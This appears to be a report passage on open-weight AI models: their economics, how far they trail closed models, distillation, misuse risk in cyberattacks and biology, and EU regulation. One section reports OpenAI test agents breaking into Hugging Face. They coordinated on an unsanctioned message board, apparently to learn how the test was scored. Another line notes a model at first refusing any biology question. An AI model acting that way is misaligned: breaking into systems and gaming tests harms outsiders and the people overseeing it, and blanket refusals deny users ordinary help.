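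In a Mozilla survey of developers about what holds open models back, the most common answer was the cost of infrastructure, at 27%, while 26% mentioned security, privacy or legal compliance. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. A bank may want a supplier it can hold legally liable. Downloading a model's weights doesn't provide one, but a company that hosts the model can accept liability.

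By the summer of 2026 usage on OpenRouter looked very different. Taboga's estimates compare the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with everything else:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Four US companies' closed models (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

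Use of the four companies' closed models almost tripled in the first half of 2026, but they lost most of their share because use of other models grew more than fifteenfold. The start-up Lindy reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its work from Claude to DeepSeek. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

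These figures exaggerate the shift. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to compare models, and its data leave out people who use ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from Anthropic. Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. If the average prices of 2025 still applied and all the other models were open, the four companies would have collected about 70% of the spending with 23% of the tokens.

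### Why companies give models away

RedMonk, an industry analyst firm whose clients include Amazon, Google and IBM, calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model". A company that publishes a model expects to earn back what it spent elsewhere.

Nvidia can recover the cost of open models by selling chips, and cloud companies can do so by renting out machines. Amazon's first open-weight model, Ergo, fits this pattern. It came out on 1 December 2026 and has 1.1 trillion weights. Amazon (2026) says customers asked for control over their AI. They can download Ergo, but Amazon also sells access to it through its cloud. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that a preview version on Amazon's newest chips produces 2,200 tokens a second there, compared with just over 400 for the standard service. IBM publishes its Granite models partly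 to sell consulting and software with them.

Giving a model away can also weaken a rival that has only models to sell. In the days around K3's release, shares in two other Chinese laboratories, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large businesses, lost about 1%. Taboga warns that earnings reports, a wider fall in chip stocks and the war between the United States and Iran also affected the market on those days. But the pattern makes sense, because Zhipu and MiniMax had been competing for the customers K3 was most likely to attract.

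China's government supports companies that build open models because it wants the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. RedMonk describes an $8 billion national investment fund that helps companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Local governments also give out vouchers for computing power. Taboga cautions against assuming that a subsidy explains any one model's low price, since good engineering and commercial strategy can lower it too.

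*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out which models a company will open. In the game, a developer chooses how open to make its AI model, and a specialist company then decides how much to spend on adapting it. The developer opens a weak model so that specialists can improve it, since few customers would pay for it as it is. It closes a strong model, which can earn subscriptions without their help. Google follows this pattern, releasing small Gemma models openly while keeping Gemini closed.

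### How steady the sponsors have been

Meta has followed the same logic over time. It released Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but never released those of Behemoth, a much larger model it announced later. In spring 2026 it described Muse Spark as "not suitable for open sourcing", but it published an open version once it had a better model to sell. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it never had to publish its models.

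The Chinese laboratories have been more consistent about publishing their best work. RedMonk finds that they usually release weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American companies have often taken a hundred days or more. K3 took 11 days and its successor, K3.1 Pro, took 12. A young company may have little choice but to publish its weights if few foreign customers trust it with their data, because those customers can then run the model elsewhere.

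That reason could fade as the companies grow. Moonshot was reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, a hundred times its annual revenue in June. New shareholders will want to know why it gives away its main product. Its tighter licence and DeepSeek's higher prices may be early signs of that pressure. The evidence from Alibaba is mixed, because it published a previously closed model but gave only the small version an ordinary open source licence.

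So far, new sponsors have appeared when others pulled back. Chinese laboratories overtook Meta, and Amazon joined a year after Garman's remark. RedMonk counts 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open in some form. Users of open models need at least one of these companies to keep paying, but not any particular one.

When a company stops supporting an open source program, users can pay a few developers to keep improving it. Users of an abandoned model can keep running and fine-tuning it, but they would need another sponsor to pay for training a successor. How much this matters depends on how quickly old models lose their value.

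### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, it identifies the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor led with 368. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

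The gap grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. K3 was 95 days behind at release, DeepSeek R1 130 and Llama 3.1 71, so these releases show no clear trend. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2024 the research institute Epoch AI put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In September 2026 Mozilla reported an average of about four months, also from Epoch's data.

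In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one index and projected that the gap would close on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured the gap at 93 days on a related index. Dborin had not taken the forecast seriously. He found that the average gap across 18 separate tests had stayed just under five months for the whole period.

A single score leaves out a model's cost and speed, as K3 shows. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis' main index at its release, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its list price for output was half of Sol's, but it used about twice as many tokens as a typical model to answer the same questions. Running the full set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5. GLM-5.2, a slightly weaker open model from Zhipu, completed them for $712 and was more than five times as fast. According to Willison (2026) in *Introducing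 Kimi K3.1 Pro*, K3.1 Pro came out in October at two-thirds of K3's price, the same price as one of OpenAI's models.

The gap also depends heavily on the kind of work. Amazon compared Ergo with its competitors on public tests and on its own tasks, which it keeps out of training data:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
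|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, programming) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public, science) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| AI SWE (private, programming) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (private, very long tasks) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

K3.1 Pro beat all three closed models in the table on the public programming test, but it was at least 20 points behind each of them on Amazon's private programming tasks. On very long tasks, the open models scored less than half as much as any of the closed ones. Amazon has an obvious interest in showing Ergo ahead of Kimi. It has also invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, but since it is launching an open model itself, it has little reason to make open models look bad in general. The gap is also wider in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months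 behind on cyber* found the best open model half a year or more behind.

A user who keeps a model its developer has abandoned will fall behind within months on hard tasks, but the same model may be good enough for years for sorting invoices or summarising meetings. Li and colleagues found that customers kept using old versions of Qwen and DeepSeek after better ones came out, possibly because they had already tested the old versions and adjusted their products to them.

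### Distillation

Closed competitors may have indirectly paid for some of the development of open models through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models, and Google makes its small Gemma models from Gemini. The dispute is about distilling the model of a competitor whose terms forbid it.

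In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract about 16 million exchanges from Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said they concentrated on programming, reasoning and tool use, which later became K3's strengths. According to Taboga, Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3. That summer, RedMonk called the accusations unsubstantiated.

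In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

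Anthropic says distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, takes much less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American ones, but not level with them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells models that are distilled this way, but there are independent reasons to think that distillation has limits. Even millions of answers contain very little text compared with the trillions of tokens in a full training run. Training on them can improve a model that somebody has already paid to train, but can't replace that earlier training.

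Training on another model's answers also helps less on long tasks. Suppose a distilled model departs from its teacher's behaviour in 1% of steps. Over 10 steps it has about a 10% chance of departing at least once, and over 200 steps the chance is 87%. After departing, it may be in a situation that the teacher's examples don't cover and that it hasn't learned to recover from. A model trained by reinforcement learning has practised recovering from its own mistakes. Closed developers also make copying harder by showing only the conclusion or a summary of their models' reasoning.

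Distillation would explain why open models do so much better on DeepSWE than on Amazon's longest tasks, but so would smaller training budgets, and the scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. If distillation accounts for much of the recent progress and closed developers manage to block it, the sponsors of open models would have to spend more or fall further behind.

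## Whether publishing weights adds to the harm others can do

A bank can test a published model before deciding whether to install it, but a hospital has no say in whether a criminal uses the same model to break into its systems. The added risk to the hospital depends on how much more the criminal can do with the weights than without them. Researchers call this the marginal risk of a release. They disagree about its size, and the evidence looks quite different for hacking and for biology.

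### Why nobody can take back a release

A security patch protects everyone who installs it, but releasing a safer version of a model does not stop a criminal from using the old one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. People who have the weights can also remove safeguards that the developer trained into them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one person's altered copy can then reach many others. They wrote the framework for the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the international name of Zhipu, which publishes the GLM models.

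Open source code that can be used in attacks can be just as hard to recall. Artex lets AI models break into computer systems, and companies can use it to test their own defences. Its developer published it in the summer of 2026 and took it down on 8 October, after criminals had started using it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the program. Some belonged to researchers and security teams, but the withdrawal didn't stop the program from spreading.

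The danger from a published model changes over time, though. A model that is good at finding flaws in today's software becomes less useful to attackers as companies fix those flaws. It can also become more useful if somebody writes a better program for directing it or if the hardware to run it gets cheaper. Tests before a release measure only what people can do with the model at that time.

### When disclosure helps defenders

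Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity. Soldiers in the Second World War learned that loose lips sink ships. The legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out when each slogan is right. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
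|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

An army that published a map of its minefields would help the enemy and learn almost nothing in return. A bank that publicly describes a new kind of fraud helps other banks prevent it but may also give criminals ideas, so it would prefer to tell only the other banks.

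Swire explains the difference between soldiers and programmers by arguing that secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden trap may catch the first soldiers who come along, but hackers can easily try a firewall thousands of times and learn something from each attempt. They will probably discover its weaknesses whether or not anyone publishes them. The security specialist Dave Aitel objected on a mailing list that Swire had made computer and physical security look too similar. Aitel wrote that people know when someone has stolen their chair but may not know when someone has hacked them.

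According to Swire, the open source argument assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to other people. The last two assumptions could well hold for a published model. Outsiders can study it, and a hospital's security staff can run it against their own network. The first is much more doubtful. An attacker who reads a firewall's code learns about one defence, whereas an attacker who has the weights of a capable model has a tool that works against many targets.

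That puts capable models nearest to Swire's information-sharing category, where the obvious solution is to tell only the defenders. That is hard when there are millions of defenders and no reliable way to distinguish them from attackers. Swire thinks disclosure does the most good under those conditions, so his model doesn't settle the question for AI.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined this question after a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. One of them also drew a comparison with software security, noting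 that researchers often keep software flaws secret for only about a month.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubt that the norms for software flaws fit AI. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and most computers can install the fix over the internet. Many misuses of AI have no comparable remedy. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. The problem can be worse in biology because researchers may fail to find a defence at all; there is still no vaccine for HIV, for example.

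Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that a publication helps attackers who have enough skill and money to use it but not enough to have produced the work themselves. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing a model's weights extends this zone to people who could never have afforded to train the model.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does less for security than publishing software flaws, and that it would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out every other benefit of publication, such as scientific progress and economic growth, and they took no measurements. The old norms may still work when someone uses a model to find flaws in software, because the remedy is an ordinary software fix, but they probably don't work when someone uses it to learn about pathogens.

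### A six-step test of marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to study one threat at a time. It defines marginal risk as the risk that open models add beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already pose. Its 25 authors include people from Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, all of which have an interest in open models. The table gives the paper's six steps and a short version of its answers for one threat, the automated search for software flaws.

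| Step | Question | Answer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who might do what? | Lone hackers, small groups or governments could search software for flaws automatically |
| 2. Existing risk | How serious is the threat without open models? | Already serious, since search tools were common and an attacker needs only one flaw |
| 3. Existing defences | What protects people now? | Several layers of security, the same search tools, and rewards for people who report flaws |
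| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What have open models added? | No known case of an attacker using one successfully for this purpose |
| 5. Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt? | Yes, by adding models to their own tools, and they have better access to their own systems |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | That defenders keep better tools and use them, and that better models don't upset the balance |

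Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models for this threat to be low. They reached a very different conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Such images had existed for years, but open models made them much easier to produce, and anyone could get around the restrictions that a closed model's developer would enforce. The images had already harmed people. Because the models were small enough to run on a phone, nobody could realistically stop the models from spreading. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more promising to act against the distribution of the images and of models made specifically to produce them.

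They applied the same steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Seger and colleagues, who favour withholding the most capable models, wrote one of the six, a discussion of cyberattacks. The six studies hadn't shown that open models would make misuse worse than it already was, though their conclusions may still be right.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. It can't reveal a threat nobody has thought of, and it doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits. The choice of baseline can also hide a large increase. Suppose every new open model is 10% more useful to attackers than the last. Each developer could truthfully say that its release adds little to what is already available, but after ten releases attackers would have 2.6 times as much help as they started with. Shevlane and Dafoe had anticipated a version of this problem. They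 advise researchers not to excuse a publication by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing, and to ask what they would want everyone in the field to do.

### Cyberattacks with cheap models and stolen access

The fourth answer in the table is out of date. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already predicted that most groups of attackers would adapt commercial and open-source models, and that capable open models would probably make this easier. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, of 24 November 2026, describes what had happened since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers were pairing programs like Artex with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers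 sell access to models without the permission of the companies that run them.

The NCSC did not think the attacks were new in kind, since the AI agents exploited known types of weakness with tools that attackers already had. But the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. They could find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might have gone unnoticed for years. They were also fairly easy to detect because they were noisy, though future versions may be quieter. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw.

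The FBI put more emphasis on what unskilled people could now do. It said Artex lets attackers with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once, and some intrusions took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. Artex works with both open and closed models. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' installations that the FBI analysed, because they were capable and fairly cheap and had no observable guardrails against this kind of work. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) also reports Amazon's finding that some groups were stealing the keys customers use to access AI models, then using the stolen access to look for more keys.

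These reports show that attackers use open models, but they don't show how much of the harm comes from publishing the weights. The FBI didn't say whether attackers had downloaded DeepSeek's models or were paying DeepSeek or another host to run them. If they were paying DeepSeek, they could have done the same with a closed model at the same price, provided its developer tolerated misuse to the same degree. Attackers with stolen or resold access didn't need open weights either. However, closed developers can cancel that access once they notice it, and attackers may then have to find another supplier, whereas nobody can revoke access to weights that attackers have already downloaded.

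AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company's network gives a better idea of the difference in cost. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. At list prices, a full-length attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus. DeepSeek's V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attempt cost $1.19, so an attacker could make about 70 for the price of one with Opus.

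The simulated network had no staff defending it, which makes the results more alarming than they would be against a well-defended company. AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of the open models. AISI's findings on what models can do and the NCSC's on what attackers have done both point to lower costs more than to new kinds of attack. For someone who wants to attack thousands of poorly protected organisations, lower costs may matter more than having the best model.

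Attackers who want the best model may still prefer a closed one. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, was competitive with closed models of its time on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face during one of the company's tests of hacking skills. OpenAI keeps its leading models closed. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

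OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as exposed login details.

This happened without any criminal having to download anything. Keeping weights closed lets a developer control its customers' access, but it doesn't protect outsiders from the developer's own mistakes. AISI drew a similar lesson from another incident that summer, warning in a statement quoted by UKTN (2026) that harm may also come from capable agents in internal research settings that act beyond their authorised scope. A fair estimate of marginal risk therefore can't treat closed models as harmless. Kapoor and colleagues made the same point in 2024 about the safeguards on closed models,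 which people can sometimes get around.

The break-in is weak evidence that open models are safer. If OpenAI had published the same models, other people could have run the same agents with even less supervision. OpenAI could at least stop its own agents and change the test. It could also be held responsible, and California sued it in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. With an open model, responsibility may be divided among the developer, someone who altered the model and someone who ran it, and Kapoor and colleagues found no settled norms for dividing it.

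It is also unclear whether publishing weights makes runaway agents more likely. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They plan to add it if such evidence appears.

### What a trial with 153 novices found

Two studies from 2024, which Kapoor and colleagues cite, compared language models with the internet as sources of information relevant to biological attacks. Neither found that the models added significantly to what people could find online. But information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to do difficult laboratory work.

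Hong and colleagues tested that part in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted a core set of biology tasks in a laboratory. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the set, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

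This is some of the best evidence available, because it measures people's hands-on work instead of how well a model answered questions. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the percentages amount to only about four people in one group and five in the other. Even if AI had doubled the number who finished, from five to ten, the result would not have been statistically significant with a group of that size. In a later analysis that combined the separate tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have been a modest hindrance or a considerable help.

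The models also date from mid-2025. By late 2026 several open models were more capable than any the participants could have used, and the trial doesn't show how much difference this would make. It did not compare open models with closed ones, so its evidence about publication is indirect. If even the best AI gives novices little practical help, publishing a similar model can't give them much more.

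That inference applies only to novices. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, the people who gain most are those who already know enough to use the help but not enough to do without it. Someone with a few years of laboratory training might get much more from a model than a beginner who struggles with the equipment. A trial with such people would be more informative about the worst cases but harder to run safely.

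Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how capable a malicious user could make the larger one in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Even the most dangerous versions did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the level that the company classed as high risk. They added at most a little to what people could already do in biology with other open models.

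OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because of these results. Testing an altered model is better than testing only the version with its safeguards intact, since attackers won't limit themselves to that version. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and another team might have found a way to draw more capability from it. The comparison with other open models also has the baseline problem, because a release that adds "slightly" to the last one becomes part of the baseline for the next.

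### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can't monitor a model after publishing it, but can decide what the model learns. An open model needs protection that still works when someone tries to remove it, and one possibility is never to teach it the dangerous material. Closed developers can rely more on refusals. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, noticed that Anthropic's Claude Fable at first tended to refuse any biology question.

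In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about potentially dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained these models from scratch and compared them with one trained on all the data. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did no worse on unrelated ones. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

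O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous information could still use that information if someone supplied it along with a question, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best against people who don't know what to look for. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of its training data. The filter has to catch nearly all of the dangerous text among hundreds of billions of words, and it will remove some harmless biology as well.

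In its July statement, Anthropic mentions another approach, training a model in modules, which it has studied with the company AE Studio. If the dangerous knowledge ends up in a separable part, a developer could keep that part for approved users and publish the rest. The developer also wouldn't have to train two large models, one with the knowledge and one without.

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, tested a related method of separating knowledge. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, confining what it learned about biology to certain weights, which they then deleted. Relearning the biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method of making a finished model forget. Their method also worked better than filtering when some of the training text was mislabeled, a common problem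 with huge collections. But the model was thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3, and general biology is a much broader subject than the knowledge a developer would want to remove.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Signatories of the July letter argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', but Amodei doubts that broad access favours defenders. Whether it helps defenders more than attackers depends on what defenders can do with a model once they have it.

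Published models can help defenders a great deal in cybersecurity. If a software company runs a published model on its own code and fixes the flaws it finds, an attacker who later runs the same model will find much less. Software makers have been fixing flaws at a record rate. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026, according to a speech by the head of the NCSC reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Open models don't account for all of these fixes, since defenders can use closed ones too. But with an open model, a company can keep confidential code on its own machines, and no supplier can block legitimate security work.

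Fixes protect only the organisations that install them. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a program and 95% install a fix within a month. The other 500 are worse off than before if an attacker's AI agents can check all 10,000 addresses overnight, because a human attacker might never have reached them. The slow response to Heartbleed suggests that 95% is optimistic. Publishing weights can therefore make careful organisations safer and careless ones less safe, and the harm may appear before the benefit.

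The NCSC's Dave Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. He quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive ones political. An attacker loses little if an agent fails. A hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network may shut down its own wards, so somebody has to approve the changes first. Chismon doesn't consider autonomous defences mature enough to rely on. But his argument applies to AI in general. It counts against publishing weights only to the extent that open weights give attackers something they couldn't have rented or stolen, and so far that seems to be mainly low cost and access that nobody can cut off.

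In biology, defenders can do much less with the same model. It might help a laboratory design a vaccine, but Amodei's example of Operation Warp Speed suggests that testing, making and distributing one would still take far longer than fixing software. If AI ever gives attackers substantial practical help, giving everyone the same model seems unlikely to make up for it.

Attackers face physical obstacles too, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests these were still considerable in 2025. Governments can add to them, for instance by requiring companies that make genetic material to check their customers' orders, which works whichever model a customer used. The added biological risk therefore looks small for the models tested so far, but the evidence is thin and older than the best open models, and a mistake could do far more harm than a wave of computer break-ins.

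The two fields also differ in what a developer can leave out of a model. Most users of a general model never need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that removing it has little effect on how useful the model is to them. Finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as finding any other bug, so removing that ability would make the model worse at programming, and few people would choose to download it.

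## How laws and release rules treat open models

The European Union and the United States each treat open models more leniently than closed ones in at least one respect, while China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both. So far, only the European Union has a law in force that sets limits on this leniency.

### The duties that the EU lifts

The EU's AI Act regulates providers, the companies or people who place a general-purpose AI model on the European market. A developer who uploads a model to a public website for download is a provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the current text of the law's main article on these models, a provider has to:

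- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and show it to regulators on request;
- explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build it into their products;
- have a policy for complying with European copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The first two duties and the requirement to appoint a representative do not apply if the provider releases the model under a free and open source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The copyright policy and the training summary are still compulsory.

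The European Commission (2025) explained this split in guidelines that July. Providers of open models can skip some of the paperwork because public weights already make a model fairly transparent, and because open models help research and economic growth. But an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal anything about the training data, or show that the developer respected copyright. Nobel and colleagues and Marcus make much the same complaint about open weights, though they want much more of the data published than a summary.

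Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) report in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* that French President Emmanuel Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open source providers such as Mistral, a French company.

### Which licence terms keep the exemption

Suppose a Canadian company trains a language model with 10²⁴ operations and puts the weights, the architecture and instructions on Hugging Face. The EU AI Act applies because the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. The licence is free and lets anyone use, change and share the model, subject to one condition, and whether the company qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption depends on that condition.

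| Condition in the licence | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use the model to develop biological weapons | Yes | Safety terms are allowed if they are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory |
| Anyone who shares a modified version must use the same licence | Yes | Open source licences commonly require this |
| Research use only | No | The licence must permit commercial use |
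| Companies with over 700 million monthly users need a separate licence | No | The guidelines rule out limits based on the number of users |
| Hospitals must buy a commercial licence | No | The guidelines rule out separate licences for particular uses |
| Nobody may use the model "unethically" | Probably not | The term has no objective meaning |

If the company's license includes both the ban on biological weapons and the 700-million-user limit, the company loses the exemption because of the user limit, even though only a handful of companies have that many users. It then has to write the documentation, inform its business customers and appoint a representative in Europe. If it removes the limit, it needs only the copyright policy and the training summary.

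The Open Source Initiative would reject the ban on biological weapons as well, because its definition doesn't let a licence exclude any field of use. The EU's rule is therefore looser on safety terms, and it doesn't require the training code. Both reject commercial limits. Llama 3.2's licence had the 700-million-user limit, so it would fail under either, and the "limited commercial terms" of Meta's Muse Spark Open probably would too.

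The European Commission also refuses the exemption if the developer requires something in return for the model, such as buying support or handing over personal data that isn't needed for security. The developer may still verify who is downloading the model, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. This check covers only the first recipients, because the licence must let them pass the model on to anyone.

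A ban on certain uses is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly forbade. A court can punish someone for breaking a licence only after someone finds out who did it.

### Why models with systemic risk get no exemption

If the Canadian company had used more than 10²⁵ operations to train its model, its licence would make no difference. The Act presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause serious harm on a large scale. Chun and colleagues report that the 10²⁵ threshold was a compromise between factions that wanted 10²⁴ and 10²⁶.

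The exemption rests on the idea that publishing a model makes it transparent, but transparency doesn't make a dangerous model safe. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of any model with systemic risk, open or not, must notify the Commission during development and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security, including evaluating it, testing it against attacks and reporting serious incidents.

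The largest open models probably exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights at a time, so it would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained even its 8-billion-weight Qwen 3 model on 36 trillion tokens, which took only 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold, because the model is so small.

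Computing power is a crude measure of a model's danger. A developer can use distillation to get more capability from the same amount of training, so a model just under a computing threshold may be more dangerous than an older one above it.

The Act therefore reflects parts of three of the four views on open weights. Smaller open models get some of the favourable treatment that the July letter's signatories want. The training summary partly meets the demand for information about data. Above the threshold, providers of open and closed models have the same safety duties, much as Amodei proposes, although they do most of the testing themselves.

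Some of these duties have little effect once a model's weights are public. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless when anyone can download them, and a developer who can't see how people use its model will often learn about a serious incident from the news. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps providers comply, acknowledges this. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the models.

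The guidelines also say when someone who alters a model becomes its provider. The main test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough guide is whether the change took more than a third of the computing used for the original training. For the small Qwen 3 model, that means fine-tuning on about 12 trillion tokens. Almost nobody does this, so a hobbyist who teaches the model about one subject, such as British pints, need not worry about becoming its provider. Removing a model's safeguards also takes very little computing, so it would fall below the threshold too. To treat the person who did it as the provider, the Commission would have to argue that the change in risk was significant enough on its own.

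### What the EU has enforced since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't punish violations. Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines since 2 August 2026. It can also make a provider withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

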